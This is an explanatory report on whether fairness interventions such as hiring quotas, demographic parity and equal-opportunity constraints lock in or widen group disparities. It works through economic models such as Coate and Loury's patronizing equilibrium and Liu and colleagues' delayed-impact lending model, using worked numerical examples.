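# How fairness interventions can lock in historical bias, and the evidence from hiring, lending and credit scoring

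## What fairness interventions are and what it means for one to lock in a disparity

A fairness intervention is a rule, constraint or programme that an employer, lender or government adopts to reduce a gap between groups in who gets hired, who gets a loan or who has a good credit score. Examples include anonymous job applications, hiring quotas, loan programmes for groups that banks have tended to refuse, and mathematical constraints on the software that ranks applicants. Economists, computer scientists and lawyers have studied whether such measures close the gaps they target. Some of that research examines whether they can instead keep a gap open or widen it by changing people's behaviour, finances or records.

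Suppose a bank approves loans for everyone with a credit score above 650. Members of group B have lower scores on average than members of group A, so fewer of them get loans. To narrow the difference, the bank lowers the cut-off for group B to 600, and approvals in B rise at once. The later effect on B's scores depends on whether the newly approved borrowers, those with scores between 600 and 650, repay their loans. If most of them do, their scores rise and some will soon qualify under the old cut-off. If many default, B's average score may end up lower than before the change.

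A credit score is a number, computed from a person's borrowing record, that lenders use to predict whether the person will repay. Repayment tends to raise the score, and default lowers it, usually by more. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) express this as a formula in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*: if a borrower repays with probability p, the expected change in score is p times the points gained by repaying, minus (1 − p) times the points lost by defaulting. If repayment adds 20 points and default takes away 60, a borrower with a 90% chance of repaying can expect to gain 12 points, and a borrower with a 60% chance can expect to lose 12. The break-even point is a 75% chance. Real scores also change for other reasons, and a refused application can lower a score by a few points, but a default lowers it far more.

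### Four families of intervention

Besides lowering a cut-off, an organisation can hide information from the decision-maker. An employer may strip names from CVs, or a bank may leave a variable out of its scoring formula because it tracks race or sex. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) point out in a textbook chapter, *A broader view of discrimination*, that hiding a trait achieves little where other facts reveal it, and that dropping a useful variable can also do harm. Their example is open-source software, code that volunteers write and share. Contributors tend to be better engineers, but many open-source communities are hostile to women and minorities. A company that ignores such contributions makes weaker hires on average and penalises the people who put up with the hostility and learned the skill anyway. A related measure is to take discretion away from staff altogether. The chapter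 cites a 2002 study in which Gates, Perry and Zorn associated automated mortgage underwriting with a rise of nearly 30% in approval rates for minority and low-income applicants, and with better prediction of default.

A second family of interventions constrains selection rates or error rates. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a common form of automated selection, in which software estimates each applicant's chance of success and the institution accepts everyone whose estimate exceeds a threshold. A fairness constraint requires certain rates to match across groups. To meet it, the institution often has to set a different threshold for each group, as the bank did above.

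Another family of interventions is preferences and subsidies, such as hiring quotas, extra points for applicants from one group, and cheaper loans. In the United States, special purpose credit programmes lend to groups whose members would otherwise go without credit or get it on worse terms. Preferences and constraints overlap. Where the number of places is more or less fixed, as in hiring, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan treat most algorithmic constraints as preferences, because giving a place to one group takes it from the other.

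Institutions can also correct the data they use to make decisions. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that identified high-risk patients in the US health system. The software predicted the cost of care as a proxy for need. Because the system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the software gave Black patients lower risk scores. Predicting need directly would correct this. A bank might fix errors in credit files, or find a way to learn whether the people it refused would have repaid.

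Training, outreach and workplace support narrow gaps too, but they change the applicants or the workplace and leave the selection rule alone.

### Three definitions of equal treatment

Anyone who constrains selection or error rates has to decide which rates should be equal, and the usual choices conflict. Suppose a bank has 90 loans to make and 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In A, 60 applicants would repay, and in B, 30 would, so the groups' qualification rates are 60% and 30%. If the bank can tell exactly who will repay and has no fairness constraint, it lends to those 90 applicants, and all of them repay.

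Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, so the bank must make 45 loans in each. All 45 borrowers in A repay, but only 30 people in B would repay, so 15 of the loans in B default while 15 qualified applicants in A get no loan.

Equal opportunity requires that qualified people be selected at the same rate in each group. If the bank lends to 80% of the qualified applicants in each group, it makes 48 loans in A and 24 in B. A's selection rate is then twice B's, just as its qualification rate is.

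Equalised odds keeps that condition and adds another: unqualified people must also have the same chance of selection in each group. Course slides from the University of Toronto describe equalised odds as requiring equal true positive and false positive rates, and equal opportunity as requiring only equal true positive rates. The extra condition matters when the bank makes mistakes. Suppose it lends to 80% of the qualified people in each group and mistakenly lends to 10% of the unqualified, which is 4 of the 40 in A and 7 of the 70 in B. This satisfies equalised odds. If the bank instead mistakenly lent to 21 of the 70 in B, or 30%, it would still satisfy equal opportunity but not equalised odds.

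| Rule | Group A: repaid / defaulted | Group B: repaid / defaulted | Share of B's loans in default |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 60 / 0 | 30 / 0 | 0% |
| Demographic parity | 45 / 0 | 30 / 15 | 33% |
| Equal opportunity at 80% | 48 / 0 | 24 / 0 | 0% |
| Equalised odds, with 10% errors | 48 / 4 | 24 / 7 | 23% |

In the last row, the bank approves qualified applicants at the same rate in both groups, and unqualified applicants at the same rate in both groups. Yet 23% of B's borrowers default against 8% of A's, only because a larger share of B's applicants are unqualified. Those defaults go into credit files and affect how the bank sees group B.

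### Discrimination in economics and in law

Economists use the term statistical discrimination for judging a person partly by the real or supposed average of their group. An employer who can't observe how reliable an applicant is and guesses from the applicant's race is doing this, even without disliking the group. US law uses the term disparate treatment for treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice burdens a protected group more than others without adequate justification.

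These two legal ideas can conflict. A lender that sets separate thresholds by race may even out the results but face a claim of disparate treatment, while one that uses a single threshold may face a claim of disparate impact if the results are lopsided. According to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, many institutions prefer to drop variables partly because they want to avoid disparate-treatment claims.

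In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the main US credit-discrimination regulation, issued a rule that removed the regulation's test for disparate impact. The rule also forbids lenders to define special purpose credit programmes by race, colour, national origin or sex, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that for-profit lenders can now hardly offer such programmes. The rule took effect on 21 July, and in October two organisations sued to stop it. Rouzer (2026) announced the lawsuit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* on behalf of the NCLC, which represents the two organisations.

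### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, decisions change the people or data that later decisions depend on. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) sorted the loops they found in 27 papers by the part of the process that a decision alters. This gave them five types, all of which a single bank can set off.

- Sampling loop: refusals discourage members of a group from applying again, so the pool of applicants changes.
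- Individual loop: a loan changes a person's actual ability to repay, for instance by paying for a course that leads to a better job.
- Feature loop: repayment or default moves the credit score, whether or not the person's underlying ability has changed.
- Model loop: the bank finds out who repays only among people it lends to, so the data for its next scoring formula leave out everyone it refused. Researchers call such incomplete records selective labels.
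- Outcome loop: the bank charges a risky-looking applicant a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

People also deliberately change their behavior in response to rules. A student who studies to meet a college's published requirements may end up better prepared, while one who only drills for the entrance test improves little besides the score. Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often fail to distinguish these responses, and assume that a decision changes people's qualifications when it may change only what the decision-maker can observe. The difference matters for lock-in because a group whose scores rise without any rise in its ability to repay can lose that gain after a run of defaults.

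Feedback can reduce a bias as well as increase it. The same researchers simulated each loop on an invented online platform where software recommends an item to 1,000 users in two groups. In the sampling simulation, users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers joined each group in proportion to its current size. The group with less interest in the item fell from 504 users to 89 after 10,000 steps and stayed near that level. In the feature simulation, the software at first underestimated one group's interest, but the loop removed the error as new clicks gradually replaced the faulty record. The researchers chose the starting conditions to display each mechanism, so the results don't show how often either outcome occurs in hiring or lending.

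### What counts as lock-in

An intervention locks in a disparity when it, or the feedback it creates, makes a gap between groups last longer or grow larger than it would have without the intervention. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, so it closes that gap the day a bank adopts it. Its effect is an open question for outcomes the rule does not set directly, such as credit scores, qualification rates, and selection rates after the rule ends.

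People who doubt fairness interventions often treat four different claims as one. Suppose a bank lowers its cut-off when group B's average score is 60 points below group A's, and we compare the groups' scores again ten years later.

The mildest claim is that the intervention fails to close the gap. If B now trails by 30 points but would otherwise have trailed by 50, the intervention may still be a success. A stronger claim is that the intervention preserves the gap. For example, B still trails by 60 points but would have trailed by only 40 if the bank had left its cut-off alone. An intervention widens the gap if B trails by 75 points but would otherwise have trailed by 60. Finally, an intervention may close the gap only while it lasts. If the bank then restores the old cut-off and the gap returns to the size it would have had anyway, the benefit was temporary, but the intervention did not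 lock in the disparity.

Fairness interventions sometimes widen a disparity. Many universities give new parents, both men and women, extra time before deciding whether to grant them tenure, a permanent academic post. Antecol, Bedard and Stearns found in 2018 that such policies raised men's tenure rates and lowered women's. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, who describe the study, presume that fathers got more work done in the extra time. They add that the policy may still have made having a child less damaging to a parent's career, which was its other purpose.

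All four claims need a comparison with no intervention, because unconstrained decisions also create feedback loops. In the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1973 model, employers cannot fully observe workers' qualifications before hiring and pay one group less. Members of that group then gain less from acquiring qualifications, so fewer of them do, and employers observe the difference and keep paying them less. The loop can arise even if the groups start with equal ability. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan stress that it is only a possibility, and anyone using it to explain a real gap has to test it against data. Ordinary recruitment can also preserve a gap more directly. Mouw found in 2002 that when predominantly white firms recruited through their employees' contacts, the probability of a Black hire was nearly 75% lower than when they used newspaper advertisements.

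Economists also disagree about whether a gap would close without intervention. In a model of partly segregated groups by Lundberg and Startz, it closes extremely slowly, while in one by Bowles and Sethi it can last forever.

Rouzer reports that the gap in homeownership between Black and white Americans was 30 percentage points in 2022, wider than in 1960, although fair-lending law dates from the 1970s. This is good evidence that the law has not closed the gap, but not that it preserved or widened the gap, which might have grown further without the law. Liu and colleagues account for this by distinguishing "active harm", in which a group's average score falls under a lending rule, from "relative harm", in which the average changes less favourably than it would under a lender free to maximise profit.

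Fairness interventions may lock in a disparity in several ways. A quota that lets members of a group into good jobs at a lower standard may give them less reason to gain skills. The economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury called the stable state that can result a patronizing equilibrium. People who receive loans they cannot repay may end up with worse credit records than if they had been refused. A rule that equalises rates in records distorted by past discrimination may preserve the distortion. Employers who can no longer see a fact about an applicant, such as a criminal record, may judge the applicant by the average of the applicant's group instead. And employers who attribute a group's success to the rule may keep their low opinion of the group and return to their old choices when the rule ends.

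## Models of hiring quotas and workers' incentives to gain skills

A hiring quota can change how many members of a group train for skilled work, because it changes how much training improves their job prospects. Economists have studied this effect mainly through models of statistical discrimination. In some models a temporary quota produces lasting equality, while in others employers meet the quota but the group it favours ends up less skilled than before.

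### Phelps and Arrow

The theory began with papers by Edmund Phelps in 1972 and Kenneth Arrow in 1973. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, point out that Phelps and Arrow trace inequality to different sources, though people often cite them together.

In Phelps's model, an employer sees a test score that measures skill with some random error. The employer's best estimate of an applicant's skill is a weighted average of the score and the mean skill of the applicant's group:

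estimate = k × score + (1 − k) × group mean

The weight k is the variance of skill divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error, so the employer relies more on the group mean when the test is noisier. Suppose k is one half and two applicants both score 110, one from a group with a mean of 100 and the other from a group with a mean of 90. The employer estimates the first applicant's skill at 105 and the second's at 100, and pays them accordingly.

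Phelps also considered two groups with the same average skill but a noisier test for one of them. High scorers from that group earn less than high scorers from the other, low scorers earn more, and average pay is equal. In 1983, Lundberg and Startz extended the model so that workers choose how much to train. Members of the group with the noisier test train less because employers give them less credit for a good score, and their average pay falls below the other group's.

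All these versions assume that the groups differ from the start, either in skill or in how well the test measures it. Arrow's loop of low pay and low training can arise without such a difference. In his model, an employer pays a fixed cost to find out whether someone hired for a skilled job has the skill, and pays a wage only to those who do. Suppose a skilled worker produces 100 and each check costs 20. If 80% of a group is skilled, the employer spends 25 on checks for every skilled worker found, and competition between employers pushes the wage to 75. If only 40% is skilled, the cost per skilled worker is 50 and so is the wage. The lower wage gives members of that group less reason to train, which may keep the skilled share at 40%.

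Fang and Moro note a loose end: unskilled workers would earn nothing in the skilled job, so they should never take it.

### How a belief confirms itself

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) turned Arrow's idea into a full model. Coate and Loury also changed the discrimination from wages to promotion, because unequal pay for the same work is plainly illegal in the United States and fairly easy to detect.

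Their workers belong to two groups, W and B. Anyone can do the basic job, but only workers who have invested in skills can do the better one. Events run in this order:

1. Each worker learns what it would cost them to gain the skills, and decides whether to do so. Costs vary from person to person, but in the same way in both groups.
2. An employer meets the worker and sees their group and a signal between 0 and 1, from a test, an interview or a trial period. Qualified workers tend to produce higher signals, but the employer cannot see the investment itself.
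3. The employer promotes the worker to the better job if the signal reaches the standard set for that group.

Promotion is worth the same to every worker, qualified or not. The employer gains from promoting a qualified worker and loses from promoting an unqualified one.

To set a standard, the employer combines the signal with a belief, π, about what share of the group is qualified. By Bayes' rule, promotion pays when

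gain / loss ≥ [(1 − π) / π] × [f_u / f_q]

where f_u and f_q measure how likely an unqualified and a qualified worker are to produce that signal. A lower π makes the right-hand side larger, so the employer demands a stronger signal. A poor opinion of a group therefore means a higher standard for its members.

The worker compares the cost of gaining skills with how much they raise the chance of promotion. They raise it little when the standard is very low, since nearly everyone is promoted anyway, or very high, since almost no one is. The incentive to gain skills is strongest between these extremes, and most of what follows depends on this pattern.

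An employer's belief about what share of a group is qualified confirms itself when it leads to a hiring standard that causes exactly that share to qualify. Often more than one belief does so. Employers may set a moderate standard for W workers because they expect many to be qualified, and find that many are, while the severe standard they set for B workers, expecting few to be qualified, leads few to train. The groups were identical at the outset, and the employers are neither hostile nor mistaken about how many workers in each group are qualified. They are wrong only if they conclude that B workers are inherently less able.

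No single employer can end this. Workers don't know which employer they will meet, so a lower standard at one firm barely affects their decision to train. If all employers and B workers could move together to the better outcome, both would gain. W workers would lose nothing, because the two groups don't affect each other in this model and, as Fang and Moro put it, could live on separate islands.

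### When a quota must work, and why it can fail

The simplest remedy would be to make employers apply one standard to everyone, which would give both groups the same reason to train. But a regulator could enforce this only if it saw everything the employer sees. Coate and Loury give the example of university tenure, where an outsider would struggle to judge whether two separate decisions applied the same standard. They therefore study a quota on results, a form of demographic parity that requires employers to promote the same share of each group.

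An employer who believes that B workers are less likely to be qualified than W workers can meet a quota by lowering the standard for B workers, raising it for W workers, or both. If B workers are a small minority, the employer loses less by changing mostly the standard for B workers.

Whether the quota removes the stereotype depends on how the share of a group that employers promote changes with the standard they set, once workers have adjusted their training to it. If that share always falls as the standard rises, the quota must remove the stereotype. Each promotion rate then corresponds to only one standard, so employers who promote both groups at the same rate must set the same standard for both, and the two groups train at the same rate. Employers come to see the groups as equally qualified and have no reason to treat them differently when the quota ends.

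The condition can fail because raising the standard has two effects. It screens out workers with weaker signals, which reduces promotions. If the standard was low, raising it also makes skills more valuable, so more workers train and more of them produce strong signals. Where the training effect outweighs the screening effect, promotions rise with the standard, and two standards can produce the same promotion rate. Employers can then meet the quota in what Coate and Loury call a patronizing equilibrium. They set a lenient standard for B workers and a tougher one for W workers, and B workers train less because they need skills less to be promoted.

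As a rough rule, they suggest that the quota will remove the stereotype if the signal reveals little about who has trained, or if training isn't worthwhile for the average worker even when the incentive is strongest. They also warn that removing the stereotype isn't always a good outcome, because employers might come to see the groups as equal by lowering their opinion of W.

### A worked example

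Coate and Loury illustrate the failure with a simple case, and Fang and Moro set out its algebra. The numbers here satisfy their conditions.

Training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the better job is worth 1. If skills raise the chance of promotion by 0.75, the 75% of the group with costs below 0.75 train. Test signals are spread evenly between 0.6 and 1 for qualified workers, and between 0 and 0.8 for unqualified workers. A signal above 0.8 is a pass, because only qualified workers reach it, and a signal below 0.6 is a fail, because only unqualified workers fall that low. Anything between is unclear. Half of qualified workers pass and half are unclear, while a quarter of unqualified workers are unclear and three quarters fail.

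An employer gains 0.25 from promoting a qualified worker and loses 1 from promoting an unqualified one, so promoting a worker whose qualifications are unclear is worthwhile only if the worker is at least 80% likely to be qualified. The likelihood is that high when at least two thirds of the worker's group is qualified.

Before the quota, employers believe that 75% of W workers are qualified. A W worker with an unclear test result then has an 86% chance of being qualified, so employers promote W workers who pass or have unclear results. A W worker with skills is certain to be promoted, while one without skills has a 25% chance. Skills therefore raise the chance of promotion by 75 percentage points, so 75% of W workers train, as employers believed.

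Employers believe that 50% of B workers are qualified. A B worker with an unclear test result has a 67% chance of being qualified, which is too low for promotion, so employers promote only the B workers who pass. Gaining skills raises a B worker's chance of promotion from zero to 50%, and 50% of B workers train, as employers believed. Employers promote 81.25% of W workers and 25% of B workers.

Now the government requires equal promotion rates. Because group W makes up 95% of workers, promoting one more B worker narrows the gap in rates as much as holding back 19 W workers. Each W worker with an unclear test result brings an expected profit of about 0.07, so an employer who holds back 19 of them loses about 1.36. Promoting a B worker who failed the test loses only 1, so employers do that instead.

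At first employers still believe that half of B workers are qualified. Promoting every B worker who passes the test or gets an unclear result brings B's promotion rate to 62.5%. To reach 81.25%, employers must also promote half of those who fail. A B worker without skills then has a 62.5% chance of promotion, so gaining skills raises that chance by only 37.5 percentage points, and only 37.5% of the next cohort trains. To keep the rate at 81.25%, employers then promote 60% of those who fail, and 30% of the following cohort trains. The share that trains falls to 26.8%, then 25.6%, and settles at 25%.

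At that point employers promote two thirds of the B workers who fail. An unqualified B worker has a 25% chance of an unclear result, which leads to promotion, and a 50% chance (0.75 × 2/3) of failing but being promoted anyway, so the total chance of promotion is 75%. Gaining skills adds the remaining 25 percentage points, and 25% of B workers train. The promotion rate for B workers is therefore 81.25%, as the quota requires: the 25% who train, plus three quarters of the 75% who don't.

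The quota also has an equilibrium in which 75% of each group is qualified and employers promote the passes and the unclear in both.

| | W qualified | B qualified | W promoted | B promoted | Promoted B workers who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the quota | 75% | 50% | 81.25% | 25% | 100% |
| Quota, equal beliefs | 75% | 75% | 81.25% | 81.25% | 92% |
| Quota, patronizing | 75% | 25% | 81.25% | 81.25% | 31% |

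The equal outcome is unstable. If employers estimate B's qualification rate at 74% instead of 75%, they promote a few of the workers who fail the test. The share of B that trains then falls to 72%, then 67%, and eventually settles at 25%. Coate and Loury conclude that, when B is a small enough minority, the patronizing outcome is the only stable one in this kind of example.

The condition fails with the same numbers. Employers can produce the patronizing outcome by setting B's standard at 0.2, which leads 25% of B to train and yields a promotion rate of 81.25%. Raising the standard to 0.4 leads half of B to train and lowers the promotion rate to 75%. Raising it to 0.6 leads 75% to train and brings the promotion rate back to 81.25%.

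So in this example the quota closes the gap in promotions at once, but it preserves the stereotype and widens the gap in qualifications from 25 points to 50. B workers are better off while the quota is in force, with more than three times as many of the good jobs at an unchanged wage. If the government repeals it, employers go back to promoting only the B workers who pass, skills again add 0.5, and half of B workers train, as before. The gap in qualifications returns to 25 points, and B's promotion rate falls back to 25%.

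A modest preference can also widen a skill gap when employers hold no stereotype. Suppose training is harder for B workers because their schools are worse. A rule that narrows the difference in promotion rates slightly lowers the standard for B workers and raises it for W workers. If both standards were below the level that gives workers the most incentive to train, fewer B workers and more W workers will train. If both were above that level, the same rule narrows the skill gap.

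### Paying workers, and raising targets slowly

Coate and Loury's alternative is to reward B workers directly when they win the better job. This bonus makes training more attractive whatever standard employers use, and the government can phase it out once employers' beliefs have changed. In the example, a bonus of 0.35 is enough. Even while employers promote only workers who pass, skills are worth half of 1.35, so 67.5% of B workers train. That is just above two thirds, so employers begin to promote those with unclear results too. When the bonus ends, skills still add 0.75, and 75% of B workers continue to train.

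They are warier of paying employers to promote B workers. Like a quota, such payments lead employers to lower their standards, and if the standard for W workers is already lenient, no such payment will remove the stereotype. The objection is weaker when the standard for W workers is not lenient. In the example, a payment of 0.2 per promotion persuades employers to accept B workers with unclear results but not those with failing ones. As a result, 75% of B workers train, and the payment can then stop.

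A less abrupt quota would also succeed in the example. Suppose the government first requires employers to promote 62.5% of B. They can comply by promoting workers who pass the test or have unclear results, but not those who fail. Skills then raise a worker's chance of promotion by 0.75, 75% of B trains, and employers keep the same promotion standard without being forced to. The harm came from demanding full equality while employers still believed that only half of B was qualified. Coate and Loury studied gradual targets in a companion paper, *Antidiscrimination Enforcement and the Problem of Patronization* (1993), which also allows for prejudiced employers. According to Fang and Moro, they found that gradually rising targets might remove disparities more reliably than an immediate demand for proportional representation.

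Coate and Loury think a quota is the only policy that can help in one situation, when employers promote no B workers. A bonus for promotion then has no effect, because no worker expects to collect it. A small payment to employers changes nothing either, and a large one leads them to promote every B worker, which again removes the reason to train.

Loury later illustrated the argument in *Who Cares about Racial Inequality?* (2000) with a supervisor who is keen to promote Black staff and overlooks their mistakes, so that they never get the honest feedback they need to improve. He adds that a lower standard harms workers' reputations even if nobody trains less. Outsiders who know that an employer applied a lower standard, but cannot see the test results, will think less of everyone it promoted. In the first round of the worked example, before any B worker has changed plans, the share of promoted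 B workers who are qualified drops from 100% to 62%. Workers who would have been promoted anyway lose some of their reputation, and so do those the employer still rejects, because they missed even the lower standard.

Loury defended some race-conscious policies rather than concluding that employers and colleges should ignore race. He favored what he called developmental affirmative action, in which people get help to prepare and are then judged by the common standard. Examples include summer workshops in mathematics and science and provisional university places.

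### Models in which equality lasts

*A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) reaches a more hopeful result by applying the rule only to first jobs. Employers must hire equal shares of each group into these jobs, but afterward they freely choose whom to keep in skilled work, based on each worker's record of good and bad results.

The groups have the same spread of ability, but training costs more in the group with the worse reputation. Hu and Chen define a group's reputation as the share of all its members who have recently done well in skilled jobs. Without the rule, a single hiring standard shuts out many able members of the lower-reputation group, so its reputation stays low and its training costs stay high. With the rule, its able members are hired, some do well, and training costs less for the next generation. Over time the groups converge,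 and employers would hire equal shares of each even without the rule.

Coate and Loury's trap does not appear in Hu and Chen's model, partly because employers observe how much each applicant has invested, though not whether the investment succeeded. A worker who invests nothing is not hired, so a lower standard never rewards someone for skipping training altogether. The result also requires that a difference in reputation between groups lead to no larger a difference in qualifications, and the proof largely assumes this rather than deriving it. If a small difference in reputation caused a large difference in training, the groups might not converge.

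Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, leave open why people gain or lose skills. An institution can tell who is qualified, and it selects in repeated rounds. If π is a group's qualification rate now, its rate in the next round is

π × f₁ + (1 − π) × f₀

where f₁ is the share of qualified people who stay qualified and f₀ is the share of unqualified people who become so. Both depend on how many qualified and unqualified members of the group the institution accepted. Demographic parity applies in every round, and the institution complies in whichever way costs it less.

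One way to satisfy the rule is to reject some qualified people from the advantaged group. Both groups then face the same selection rates and respond in the same way, so each round multiplies the gap by f₁ − f₀. If 90% of qualified people stay qualified (f₁) and 10% of unqualified people become qualified (f₀), the gap shrinks by a fifth each round. But the disadvantaged group does no better than it would have without the rule, and the gap closes because the advantaged group moves to the level the disadvantaged group was already approaching.

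The other way is to accept some unqualified people from the disadvantaged group, as an employer with the worked example's numbers would. This doesn't change how the advantaged group's qualifications develop, so if the groups become equal, they do so at that group's level, and the disadvantaged group ends up at least as qualified as it would have been without the rule. Whether they become equal depends on whether accepting unqualified people helps them gain skills or removes their incentive to. Mouzannar and colleagues find cases where the rule prevents the groups from becoming equal when they would have done so without it.

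They do not study what happens when the rule ends, but their equations imply that the institution could safely drop it once the groups are close enough to converge without it.

Employers' beliefs may also be wrong for lack of evidence. Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, treat hiring as a multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice in which one learns what an option is worth only by trying it. In such a setting, employers who underestimate a group may hire so few of its members that they never discover the error. A temporary quota could supply the missing evidence, and would no longer be needed once employers had learned from it. In Coate and Loury's model, a quota cannot correct employers' beliefs in this way, because their low opinion of B is already accurate.

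### Why the models disagree

Theory alone cannot show which of these accounts fits real workplaces, so economists have run laboratory tests and studied employers whose hiring targets have ended. The models do identify what most needs testing, which is what causes a group's skills to change. A quota discourages training if people train mainly to get a job that the quota would give them anyway. It encourages training if seeing members of their group succeed makes skills easier to acquire, or if people learn skills on the job. The models may also oversimplify by treating training as a yes-or-no choice. Craig and Fryer (2018), in *Complementary Bias*, cite a result by Altonji and Blank that patronizing equilibria disappear when workers can choose any amount of training.

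Competition for workers also changes the result. Coate and Loury fix the wage for the better job, so in the short run a quota can help B workers but not harm them. In papers that Fang and Moro survey, Moro and Norman let employers bid for workers. When more W workers train, skilled labour becomes less scarce, employers raise the standard for B workers, and B workers have less reason to train. The groups' outcomes are therefore linked, and W workers may lose if B workers catch up. Under a quota, employers pay B workers in the basic job less than they produce and W workers in that job more than they produce. Moro and Norman found that a quota can harm B workers, though its overall effect could be positive or negative.

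In a 2007 model by Fryer, an employer who discriminates against a group when hiring may favour its members later, because those hired had to meet a higher standard. In the worked example, every B worker in the better job is qualified before the quota, compared with 92% of W workers, so an employer choosing managers from among them would tend to favour B workers. In the patronizing equilibrium, only 31% of the promoted B workers are qualified, so the employer would tend to favour W workers instead.

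In Craig and Fryer's own model, employers also have to invest, for example in flexible hours or in a workplace where minority staff are welcome. Workers decide whether to apply based on an imperfect sign of whether an employer has invested. Workers who expect hostility don't train, and employers who expect no qualified applicants don't improve the workplace. A quota addresses only one side of the problem, and Craig and Fryer find it much less effective than in models where only workers invest. It may even lead minority workers to stop training. Small groups are at a particular disadvantage because a workplace improvement costs the same however few people it attracts.

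Craig and Fryer propose that the government guarantee both workers and employers a return on their investments. It would offer a job to any worker who appears qualified but whom employers turn down, and give employers a similar assurance. They cite suggestive evidence from Year Up and Per Scholas, two American training programmes that work closely with employers. In randomised trials, participants earned about 30% more than people in the control groups, while the average effect on monthly earnings across 207 other training programmes was 9.3%. They call this evidence preliminary. The programmes differ in many ways besides employer involvement, and the comparison concerns the earnings of disadvantaged young people, not the gap between groups.

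## How one round of lending under a fairness rule changes credit scores

In the hiring models, a lower standard harms a group when it gives people less reason to train. A lower lending standard can harm people more directly, even if it doesn't change their behavior, because borrowers who default end up with worse credit records. Most research on this effect starts from the lending model that Liu and colleagues published in 2018. Until then, computer scientists had mostly judged fairness rules by their effect on a fixed set of applicants. Liu and colleagues studied what happens to the applicants afterwards.

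### Two break-even points

The bank's expected profit from a loan follows the same kind of formula as the borrower's expected score change. For an applicant who repays with probability p,

expected profit = p × (profit if repaid) − (1 − p) × (loss if defaulted)

The bank's utility is its total expected profit from its loans. Liu and colleagues assume in their main simulation that repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and default removes 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment exceeds two thirds. The bank usually needs a higher chance than that to break even. If it loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it needs an 80% chance of repayment, and if it loses ten times as much, it needs about 91%.

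If a bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, lending to someone with a better than 80% chance of repaying benefits both sides on average. Between 67% and 80%, a loan tends to raise the borrower's credit score but cost the bank money. An applicant with a 75% chance, for example, can expect to gain about 19 points, while the bank can expect to lose a quarter of what it earns on a repaid loan. Below 67%, both can expect to lose. If the bank loses ten times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, the range in which loans help borrowers but cost the bank money widens to 67–91%.

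When a fairness rule makes a bank lend more to group B, the first additional loans go to people in this range. Whether the rule harms the group depends on how far beyond this range the bank lends.

### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues use an outcome curve, which plots the change in a group's mean credit score against the share of the group that gets loans. The bank lends to the highest scorers first, and the scores of people it refuses are assumed to stay the same. The curve rises as long as the next borrower has a better than two-thirds chance of repaying, then turns down and may fall below zero.

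Suppose group B has 100 applicants:

| Applicants | Chance of repaying | Expected score change from a loan | Selection rate if the bank lends this far down | Change in B's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | +63.75 | 10% | +6.4 |
| 10 | 85% | +41.25 | 20% | +10.5 |
| 20 | 70% | +7.5 | 40% | +12.0 |
| 32 | 50% | −37.5 | 72% | 0 |
| 28 | 30% | −82.5 | 100% | −23.1 |

Without a rule, the four-to-one bank lends to 20% of B, and B's mean score rises by 10.5 points. A rule that raises the selection rate to between 20% and 44% produces a larger gain. Between 44% and 72%, B's mean score still rises, but by less than it would have without the rule (relative harm). Above 72%, B's mean score falls (active harm). The ten-to-one bank lends to only 10% of B without a rule, so any rate between 10% and 55% is better for B than no rule.

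Where a rule puts the bank on this curve depends on the other group and on the groups' relative sizes. Let half of group A have a 95% chance of repaying, a quarter an 85% chance and a quarter a 50% chance, and let B make up 5% of all applicants. The bank picks the most profitable way to comply:

| Bank and rule | A approved | B approved | Change in B's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four to one, no rule | 75% | 20% | +10.5 |
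| Four to one, demographic parity | 75% | 75% | −2.5 |
| Four to one, equal opportunity | 75% | 71% | +0.2 |
| Ten to one, no rule | 50% | 10% | +6.4 |
| Ten to one, demographic parity | 50% | 50% | +8.3 |
| Ten to one, equal opportunity | 50% | 42% | +11.3 |

Because group B is small, the bank loses less by making bad loans to B than by giving up good loans to A, so it raises B's lending rate to match A's. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan lends to 75% of A, and that rate is too high for B. A bank that loses ten times as much is more cautious with both groups, and matching its rate for A leaves B better off than having no rule.

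A's mean score rises too, by 42 points at the four-to-one bank. The gap between the groups therefore grows by about 45 points under demographic parity, compared with about 32 without a rule. If B makes up a fifth of applicants, bad loans to B cost the bank more in total, and it meets demographic parity by approving 50% of each group. B's mean then rises by 8.3 points, which is still relative harm, but the gap grows by only 24 points because A also gains less.

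Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity can harm a group in cases where equal opportunity would help it, and that the reverse can also happen.

### The simulation with real scores

Liu and colleagues also ran the model on data behind the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). Federal Reserve staff obtained 301,536 anonymous credit records from the credit agency TransUnion, dated June 2003 and updated in December 2004, and matched them to demographic information from the Social Security Administration. Liu and colleagues used TransUnion's TransRisk score, which runs from 300 to 850. They compared Black people (18% of the two groups combined) with non-Hispanic white people (82%), and counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months.

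When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity caused active harm, meaning that the mean score of Black borrowers fell. Equal opportunity changed their mean score about as much as lending without a fairness rule did. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, neither rule caused active harm.

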